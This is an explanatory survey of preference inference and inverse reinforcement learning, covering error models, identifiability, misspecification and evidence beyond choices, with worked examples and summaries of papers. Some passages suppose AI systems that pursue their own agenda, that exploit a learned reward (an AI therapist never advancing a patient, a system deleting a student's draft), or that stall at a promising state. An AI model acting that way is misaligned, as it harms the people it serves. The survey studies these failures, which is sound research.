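The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and that we must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every difficulty of gathering data, and he considers it wide open.

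A perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts their mistakes, so a system that acts on it will repeat those mistakes and do no better than the person. To do better, the system needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano says this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Developers can't train it by rewarding accurate predictions, the usual way to make progress in machine learning, because predictions of behaviour are equally accurate however the error model divides behaviour into preferences and mistakes.

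Christiano thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts this approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He notes that if the human brain is optimising anything, it is probably reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's goals.

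### Lapse or aspiration

The person in the snack example shows how two sensible readings can fit the same data. The earlier calculation assumed that advance orders were free of error and that having the snack within reach added a pull of b. Suppose instead that a good resolution may also pull the advance orders towards fruit, by an amount a. With v again standing for the considered value of the snack minus that of the fruit, the records give:

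- On the spot: v + b = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- Week ahead: v − a = −ln 4 ≈ −1.39

Subtracting the second from the first gives a + b ≈ 2.48. The records determine the sum of the two pulls but not the size of each.

| Reading | a | b | v | Assistant serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The on-the-spot choice is a lapse | 0 | 2.48 | −1.39 | Fruit |
| The advance order is an aspiration the person does not really hold | 2.48 | 0 | 1.10 | Snack |
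| Half of each | 1.24 | 1.24 | −0.14 | Fruit, by a small margin |

A million more afternoons would make the total more precise and leave v as uncertain as before.

Testing the model on other foods doesn't help either. Suppose the person takes a second snack over fruit 95% of the time on the spot. The same two pulls would predict that they order it a week ahead about 61% of the time. If they did, this would support the assumption that the pulls are constant, but it wouldn't favour the lapse reading or the aspiration reading, because both predict 61%. The second snack would add two equations, but these would give the developer only one new piece of information about the pulls and values, and the snack's own value would be another unknown.

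The person may not have made a mistake. Suppose that on three days in four the snack is better for them by 1 unit, and on the other day, when they have an upset stomach, the fruit is better by 5 units. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be. On average the fruit is better by 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 units, so they order fruit. On the day, they know how they feel, and they take the snack three times in four. Both decisions are sensible, and the assistant should let them choose on the day.

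Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how hard it is to rule out new information as the reason people change their choices. They study experiments in which people choose in advance and can revise the choice later. For a common type of preference, in which options lie along a line and people like them less the further they are from a favourite, such data contradict consistent preferences only if the later ranking of two options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one, which rarely happens.

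Strack and Taubinsky also show that an observer who can put a price on people's preferences can detect inconsistency. In the upset-stomach example, the person would value the fruit 0.5 more than the snack on average on the day, as they did in advance. If they would instead pay for the fruit in advance but, on average, pay for the snack on the day, new information would no longer explain the switch well. Even then, the prices would show only that the two valuations conflict, not which one to correct.

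### What remains unclear about perfect choosers

A milder ambiguity affects even people who make no mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is the same whatever happens, so any behaviour is optimal.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Adding 10 to every reward, or measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars, never changes what someone should do, so an observer can ignore these differences. The constant reward fits any amount of optimal behaviour, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to find the right reward only for people who prefer some outcomes to others. The remaining ambiguity arises because behaviour in a single environment reveals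 too little about what people want.

Logit choice rules out the constant reward in simple cases, because someone who didn't care would take the snack half the time, not three-quarters of it. But it leaves another ambiguity when decisions unfold over time. Suppose someone can stay at home or take a bus to the gym, and we set the reward for staying at home at zero. Call the reward for the bus ride x and the reward for being at the gym y, and let the person discount the next period by a factor of 0.9. They go on about 73% of mornings, which under logit choice means that

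x + 0.9y = 1

Someone who rides to a gym may enjoy the ride and not care about the gym (x = 1, y = 0), or dislike the ride and put up with it for the gym (x = −0.8, y = 2), where x is the value they place on the ride and y the value they place on the gym. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until a gym opens next door. Then someone who only enjoys the ride has no reason to use the new gym, while someone who dislikes the ride will go to the gym more often than before.

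Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains unknown. If there are n situations with k possible actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, which correspond to the value v(s) of being in each situation. The observer can choose these values freely and still find a reward that fits:

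r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

As before, σ sets how random the choices are, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit to Cao and colleagues and to earlier work by the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

### Observing several people or environments

More varied observations can remove most of this milder ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour driven by that same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. In the bus example, suppose a second person has the same tastes but discounts the next period by 0.5, and goes to the gym on about 55% of mornings. This gives a second equation, x + 0.5y = 0.2. Solving the two equations gives y = 2 and x = −0.8, so both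 people dislike the bus and value the gym.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition a developer can check. The developer builds a matrix from the two discount factors and the probabilities of moving between situations under each action. With n situations, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. Amin and Singh show that a small number of environments is enough if the observer can design them.

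Some preferences stay hidden however many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the situation changes independently of what anyone does and of everything else in the situation. For example, someone may love sunny days, but they can't control the weather, so their choices can't show how much they love sunny days. This does little harm if the assistant can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which an observer who hasn't fully recovered the reward can still train a system to act optimally in a new environment.

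These results solve the bus problem but not the snack problem, because they assume the observer already knows how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies even if the policy π covers every environment the person could ever face, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward would fit all of that behaviour too.

### Assuming that everyone decides in the same way

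Another reply is that people probably share one basic decision process and differ mainly in what they want. Bernheim agrees that this would help. If one theory can explain everyone's choices and a rival can explain only some people's, an observer could reject the rival for everyone, including those whose choices it fits. For example, the theory that people have stable tastes, perfect foresight and no temptation might explain the choices of someone who orders fruit and then eats it. If it can't explain their neighbours' choices, the observer would stop using it for the fruit eater too.

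The assumption also rules out the planner that ignores rewards. That planner produces a single policy, so two people who behave differently in the same situation can't both be using it. But the assumption doesn't rule out the flipped explanations. If planner p and rewards R₁, R₂, … explain a whole population, then −p and −R₁, −R₂, … explain it equally well. Nor does it rule out either present bias or future bias, since both predict the same choices for everybody.

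Bernheim has two objections to this reply. First, people may not share a decision process. Studies have found activity in different brain regions when different people make the same decision, and the differences are related to what they choose. Second, a rival theory can often relabel the parts of a successful one, so that a preference in one theory is a bias in the other. Comparing choices, within or across populations, cannot separate two theories that differ only in their labels.

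### Recovering a human's and an AI's preferences

An observer can recover a good deal from behaviour with a strong enough assumption about how people choose. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, studies whether an AI that makes choices for someone follows that person's preferences or its own. In the model, the AI acts on the human's preferences with probability α, which Suleymanov calls compliance, and otherwise on its own.

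Both follow the Luce rule, which is logit choice written another way. Each option has a positive number u, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total for everything on offer. Under this rule, the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. If the AI mixes two different sets of preferences, its combined choices generally break this pattern, and the way they break it reveals the mixture. Suleymanov gives an example with three options:

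| Chooser | When x, y and z are on offer | When only x and y are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Human (observed) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| AI acting for the human (observed) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| AI following its own preferences (inferred) | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The AI picks x and y equally often from three options, but picks y more often when z is missing. To find α, the observer can guess a value, subtract that share of the human's choices from the AI's, and rescale what is left. Only α = 1/2 leaves the same odds of x to y in both columns, 1 to 2. The AI therefore follows the human half the time, and its own preferences are the reverse of the human's.

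If there are at least four options, an observer who sees only the AI's choices can usually still recover both sets of preferences. But the observer can't tell which set is the human's, because an AI that follows the human 70% of the time looks just like one that has the two sets swapped and follows the human 30% of the time.

Suleymanov's method could help show whether an AI shopping agent has an agenda of its own. But it measures the AI against the human's choices, and infers preferences from those choices by assuming the Luce rule. Suleymanov says this assumption does little harm in a laboratory, where the "human" choices may be synthetic. For real people it is a substantial assumption, because it rules out systematic mistakes. If the human data were the snacker's on-the-spot choices, the method would put their preference for snack over fruit at 3 to 1. An assistant that favoured fruit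 by 4 to 1 would then look badly misaligned, even if the person would endorse those odds on reflection.

### Making the value assumptions explicit

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

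Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though the rewards behind them are exact opposites.

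An observer could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds whenever he is ahead, most people would conclude that she wants the money. They would be making the normative, though hardly controversial, assumption that Alice acts sensibly when she has the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that her thought process could also provide evidence. If she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds a half, she seems to want money. But an observer who could see her thought process would still need to know which part of it represents winning.

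Normative assumptions of this kind cause few problems when almost everyone shares them. Nobody thinks that American tourists in London want cars to hit them, so a developer can safely build a system that assumes they don't. The snack case is harder. A developer who assumes that a calm decision outranks a hungry one sets a to zero, and the system serves the fruit. A developer who assumes that people know what they want when the food is in front of them sets b to zero, and the system serves the snack. In both cases, the data determine only the size of the other pull, and the developer's assumption determines which food the system serves.

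People also disagree about such assumptions more than they may realise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Asking users to identify their own mistakes would therefore not give a developer a fixed standard, because users' answers may depend on when and how they are asked.

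A developer could instead assume only that people are close to noisily rational, and let a flexible model learn how they deviate from noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one early attempt at this promising. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. The assumption that people are close to noisily rational is also normative. It rules out the person who always picks the worst option, but it does not decide between the lapse and the aspiration, because both readings describe someone who is noisily rational in one setting and biased in the other.

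## How much a wrong model of mistakes costs

Developers who infer preferences usually assume logit choice, which treats all error as random. Acting on the inferred reward works better than copying people if their errors are mostly random, but it can work worse otherwise.

An assistant trained on the on-the-spot records to maximise the inferred reward serves the snack every afternoon, while one trained to copy the choices serves it on 75% of afternoons. If the fruit is really better by 1.39, as the advance orders suggest, the copying assistant loses an average of 0.75 × 1.39 ≈ 1.04 per afternoon compared with always serving fruit, and the maximising assistant loses 1.39. If the snack is really better by 1.10, as the on-the-spot records suggest, the copying assistant loses about 0.27 per afternoon on average and the maximising assistant loses nothing.

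Over many decisions, the comparison depends on how many kinds of decision the person usually gets wrong. Suppose an assistant handles ten kinds, and each wrong action loses 1 unit. The person is right 75% of the time in some kinds and 25% of the time in the others.

| Kinds of decision in which the person is usually wrong | Loss from copying | Loss from maximising the logit reward |
|---|---|---|
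| 0 of 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 of 10 | 6.5 | 8 |

So even a crude model of error beats copying for someone who is usually right in most kinds of decision. But if errors do five times as much harm in the kinds that the person usually gets wrong, two such kinds out of ten are enough to make copying slightly better (a loss of 9.5, against 10 for the model).

For one-off choices among options in the records, maximising a logit reward selects the person's most common answer, which a copying system can also do at a low temperature. Inference adds something when the system faces new options, but a wrong reward can also spread a mistake to those options. Suppose the developer's only feature is sugar, and the snack has 20 grams more of it than the fruit. The inferred reward is then about 0.055 per gram, so a new snack with 60 grams more sugar than the fruit scores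 3.3 higher than the fruit, and the assistant starts buying the new snack even though the person has never chosen it.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

Checking the model's predictions doesn't reveal the problem. A developer who tests the inferred reward on next month's afternoons will find that it correctly predicts a snack 75% of the time. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued in a 2017 essay, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, that accurate predictions of what people do don't show that a model is right about what they prefer.

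Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that instead assumed the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

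### Means mistaken for ends

Inference can go wrong even when the person makes no mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, her assistant should cook them more often. If she chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In Bernheim's terms, her choice expresses a direct judgment in the first case and an indirect one in the second. A system that mistakes the second case for the first rewards eating vegetables as an end in itself, when it is only her means to health.

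Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a system that values the means can produce the worst possible result, even though it may seem that such a system should at least head in the right direction. The system moves between a starting point worth 0 per period, an intermediate step worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. At the step, it can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the start. Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the start has a 1% chance of success. If the system always tries to move on, it averages about 0.19 per period.

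Suppose the learned reward assigns +1 to the step because people like being about to reach the goal. Under this reward, staying at the step earns 1 per period, while going round earns only about 0.21. The system therefore stays at the step forever, and its true reward is −1 per period. By the general theorem, mixing even a small fixed share of anticipated value into the reward has this effect, provided that M is large enough and the start is hard enough to leave.

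The confusion can easily arise in training. A common method fits a reward to people's comparisons between short sequences of behaviour, on the assumption that people judge only what happens within each sequence. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the sequences are single steps and people also consider where each one leads, the method learns the anticipated value instead of the reward. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of the two.

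In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, a system trained on a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. An AI therapist could fail in a similar way. Patients with obsessive compulsive disorder practise resisting a compulsion, at first for a minute and later for longer. A therapist rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer exercises, especially since the rewards end when a cured patient stops coming.

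The three-state example is deliberately fragile, since it needs a good state that the system can't revisit often and a poor but promising state where it can stay. Marklund and colleagues also say that their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

### How much error a choice model can tolerate

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a mostly reassuring answer. They describe a reward by a list of numbers θ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true list and the inferred one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single decision is

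D = Σ π\*(a) · log(π\*(a) / π̃(a))

Here π\* is how the person really chooses, and π̃ is how the model predicts someone with the same preferences would choose. If the fruit is better by 1.39, the logit model predicts that the person will take the snack 20% of the time. The person actually takes it 75% of the time, so D ≈ 0.70.

Their pessimistic theorem covers decisions with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of records and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model, but whose reward the system gets wrong by more than half the largest possible error. For example, suppose actions run from 0 to 1, and θ is near 1 for people who favour high actions and near 0 for those who favour low ones. Someone takes the action 0.9, so the system infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 have a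 habit of taking actions in a narrow range around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, this habit hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes θ near 0 by far the best explanation of the record.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly. They rule it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition, with a constant c that measures its strength,

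average reward error ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is now averaged over the situations the person visits. The reward error then shrinks at least in proportion to this bound as the model improves.

In the snack case, the error in the inferred value equals the pull that the model leaves out. A pull of 0.1 would give D ≈ 0.0008 and shift the inferred value by 0.1, leaving the fruit well ahead. The actual pull of 2.48 reverses the ranking. The theorem gives little assurance at that size because the model isn't close to being right.

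Bounds of this kind can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive one for a developer who assumes the wrong discount factor. If there are two actions, rewards are no larger than 1, and the developer assumes a factor of 0.99 when the person's true factor is 0.98, the bound guarantees only that D is below 200.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds alone. They tested simulated people with false beliefs or too little patience on three small maps, and then used a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. In one version, ten real people played, and the system had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the imitation policy into the assumed model of the players, the inferred position became more accurate. But the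 researchers already had that policy, whereas a developer trying to improve a model doesn't know which changes would make it more accurate.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test. They ask whether the inferred reward recommends exactly the same best actions as the true one, or, more demandingly, whether it ranks every possible policy in the same order. They compare three models. One assumes that people act optimally. The Boltzmann model applies the logit rule to the value of each action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The maximum-entropy model instead assumes that the person will go on choosing noisily. (For one-off choices, the last two are the same.)

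| Assumed model | When the inferred reward still recommends the right actions | When it still ranks every policy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the person is optimal | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | If the person takes the best action most often | If the person follows the Boltzmann model with any noise level |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description known | If the person follows the maximum-entropy model with any noise level |

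The Boltzmann model can therefore identify the best actions even if it is wrong about how people make errors, so long as the best action is the most common one in every situation. The on-the-spot records break this condition if the snack is a lapse. A wrong noise level is harmless because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor, but this no longer holds if the noise differs between settings.

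### Why the two sets of results disagree

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between two rewards, which runs from 0 to 1. The distance ignores differences that never affect which policy is better, such as the units of reward, and is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate found that very small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong by any amount, a very wide class of models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

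The earlier bus example shows how this can happen. The person's trips revealed only that x + γy = 1, where x is the value of the ride and y is the value of being at the gym. Suppose the discount factor γ is really 0.90 but the developer assumes 0.91. Then x = −909 and y = 1,000 fit the behaviour, because −909 + 910 = 1. With the true γ, the same reward makes the trip worth −909 + 900 = −9, so a system that acted on that value would keep the person at home.

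The data don't require the developer to pick such extreme numbers. If x and y must lie between −2 and 2, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the value of the trip by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, though the developer must then be sure that the allowed rewards include the true one.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers set up the problem. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and they average over the records a person might produce. Skalse and Abate allow any reward that fits and require a guarantee that holds in the worst case. They object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues concede that it fails in some simple navigation problems.

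The measures of reward error differ too. A reward that favours the snack by 0.01 and one that favours the fruit by 0.01 are almost identical by squared distance, but they lead an assistant to recommend different foods. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original by squared distance but leaves every recommendation the same. The measure based on rankings is therefore more informative for a developer choosing what an assistant should do, though a worst case over all conceivable rewards is probably too pessimistic. The optimistic result is most useful when the developer already knows much about what the person could want and has a nearly correct model.

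### Simulated people with known preferences

Researchers can't check an inference against a real person's true reward, so most tests use simulated people. Shah and colleagues placed theirs on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards (in the naive and sophisticated ways that Evans and colleagues modelled). Each type also had a noisy version.

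The researchers compared assuming a model of how the person plans with learning one, using a neural network. One learning method started with 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known. The other had no known rewards and started from the assumption that people are close to optimal. Each score below is the reward a system would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. For the last column, an exact calculation that assumes a nearly optimal person replaced the neural network.

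| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume logit | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Naive, no noise | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Learning the bias helped on average. But for all six people without noise, the exact calculation did better than either learning method, even though five of the six were biased. The neural network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than the wrong assumption did. With noisy people the exact calculation often failed badly, so in this experiment ignoring random error usually did more harm than ignoring systematic error. One reason may be that the biased people still tended to end up at the best square, which is easy to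 recognise, while a person who takes the snack three times in four gives no such clue.

When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption that people are close to optimal, the method without known rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem had given reason to expect something like this. Shah and colleagues compared only methods of inferring rewards, so their study doesn't show how often inference would have done better than copying people's behaviour.

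Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much an observer can learn from a biased person when the observer knows the bias. They simulated several kinds of bias on random decision problems, on a small map and in a driving task, and measured how much probability the observer ended up giving to the true reward. On the random problems, every kind of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

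The driving task shows why. Each driver had one of four possible preferences, which differed partly in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever they preferred, so the observer learned almost nothing about their preferences from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. When converted to probabilities, the reported scores show that the observer typically gave the true preference a probability of about 50% after watching the three-step planners, compared with 25% after watching the seven-step planners, which is no better than a guess among four. Similarly, Kőszegi and Rabin's bettor reveals her taste in berries only because she is wrong about the coin.

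This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a biased person's mistakes as random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had learned nothing. On the small map, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. The observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In the snack case, a logit observer would be almost certain after a hundred afternoons that the snack is better, while someone who had seen no records would still give the fruit an even chance of being better.

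However, an approximate model is often enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did better in many cases than those who assumed random noise, and so did observers who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. This suggests a developer should put more effort into identifying the kind of mistake people make than into measuring it precisely. The finding is also consistent with the results of Hong and colleagues, since getting the kind of bias right brings the model much closer to the person. All of these people were simulated, though, and the researchers knew which biases they had built in.

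### Mistakes about what was on offer

A choice model must also specify which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in bright packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger bag nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

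The researchers tested five ways in which the robot's list of options could differ from the person's, with 24 randomly generated cases of each on simulated maps. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the mistake often wasn't large enough to change what the robot did. For one type, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The averages for the two most similar types were 0.23 and nearly 0.

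In the dangerous type, the robot believes the person could have taken a better option that wasn't available, and it doesn't know about some options that were. Suppose the cupboard contains only stale crackers and mouldy bread, so the person takes the crackers. If the robot believes the choice was between crackers, fruit and a snack, it sees the person take the worst of the three and wrongly infers that they like crackers best. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a generous list of options, which makes this combination of errors less likely. But a generous list isn't always safe, because it can include good options that the person never considered, as with the peanuts.

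An AI adviser can also misread what is on offer. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) describes an adviser that turns the real menu into its own version and recommends the best item on that version. In an example adapted from the paper, the adviser shares its user's ranking of fruit first, the snack second and crackers third, but it mistakes fruit for the snack, the snack for crackers and crackers for fruit.

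| On offer | What the adviser thinks is on offer | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit and snack | Snack and crackers | Snack |
| Fruit and crackers | Snack and fruit | Fruit |
| Snack and crackers | Crackers and fruit | Fruit, which isn't available |
| All three | All three | Fruit |

An observer who saw only the first row would think that the adviser preferred the snack, although the adviser ranks the options as the user does. The full set of recommendations passes several consistency tests, including one for cycles among pairs, but it fails the weak axiom of revealed preference because the adviser recommends the snack when fruit is available and fruit when the snack is available. Kops and Tsakas prove that an adviser whose recommendations satisfy this axiom across all menus behaves as if it had read every menu correctly.

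Offering one food at a time is a simple way to test an adviser that swaps labels in this way. If it recommends the snack when only fruit is on offer, it has the labels wrong, and an observer who knows how it swaps them can work out its ranking from its other recommendations. If the adviser misreads labels less systematically, its ranking is harder to recover because several rankings may fit the same recommendations, so it can agree with its user on every menu and still have different preferences.

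## What evidence beyond ordinary choices can add

The choice records do not show whether taking the snack is a lapse or ordering the fruit is an empty resolution. To find out, the developer can ask people what they want, look at choices made with more thought, see whether people will limit their own options, or ask how happy they are. All four methods have their own errors, so the developer also needs a reason to trust them over the choice records.

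### Choices against written instructions

People who use an AI agent can simply tell it what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether such instructions work better than a record of past choices. Their analysis covers 267 American adults, who went through four steps:

1. They chose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs.
2. With those choices in view, they wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar pairs.
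3. They decided whether an AI acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions.
4. They chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the AI's.

At the end, the researchers randomly selected one lottery from those the person and the AIs had chosen and played it for real money, which gave people a reason to write useful instructions.

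Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of people's new choices when given only each person's 13 earlier choices, 71% when given only the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices improved predictions as much as the instructions did, as long as they did not come from the easiest pairs.

People differed widely around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Few people seemed to know which group they were in. Excluding ties, 56% had picked the better source for their AI, which is not statistically different from chance.

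Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from each person's choices, the match rate rose to 73%. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. This supports their explanation, but Claude's instructions were bound to resemble the choices they came from. If some people wrote down how they *wanted* to choose and then chose differently, their instructions would be counted as badly written in this experiment.

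Some agents will have both sources and find that they conflict. When they did, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang link this to differences in how the two companies train their models. A user who supplies both sources may not realise that the choice of model affects which one the agent follows.

### Matching people who depart from standard theory

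The advantage of choices over instructions was larger for people who depart from expected utility theory. In one test, people choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second pair divides each probability in the first by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both. Many people switch, as in the Allais paradox.

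Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, the two AIs did about equally well. With each additional reversal, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for instructions but only 2.6 points lower for choices, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger for people with four reversals than for people with none. This may be because people who follow the theory only have to describe how much they value different sums of money, while others would also have to describe how they treat probabilities.

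But a higher match rate doesn't show that the AI serves these people better. The rate rises whenever the AI reproduces a reversal, whether the person would defend that reversal or be embarrassed by it. Researchers can find out which by showing people the conflict and letting them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could revise those choices. Many wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit, which suggests that the original choices were mistakes.

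By contrast, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) modified this method in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and concluded that worries about bias in the original were justified. About 25% of their participants broke a rule in a way that allowed a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional. If the same share applied to Ellis and Huang's reversals, an AI that matched them all would do what the person intended about 70% of the time and repeat a mistake the rest of the time. This estimate is rough because the 70% covers several different rules.

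An assistant could use the same method by pointing out two conflicting choices its user has made and asking whether they want to change either. It would then be giving the user's reflective answer more authority than the original choices. That seems reasonable for lotteries, where people can see everything relevant on one screen.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Lotteries offer little temptation, and Ellis and Huang leave to later research the cases where impatience makes people's choices differ from what they say. On social media, people regularly spend time on things they say they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering.

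The researchers collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The second set matters because users had chosen whom to follow. Any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

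Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with posts in chronological order, so by the standard of revealed preference they prefer it. But users rated posts from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically spread), and they rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Those political posts expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility to the other side. They also left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

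Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the user's political opponents and posts that attacked the user's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side as the engagement feed did.

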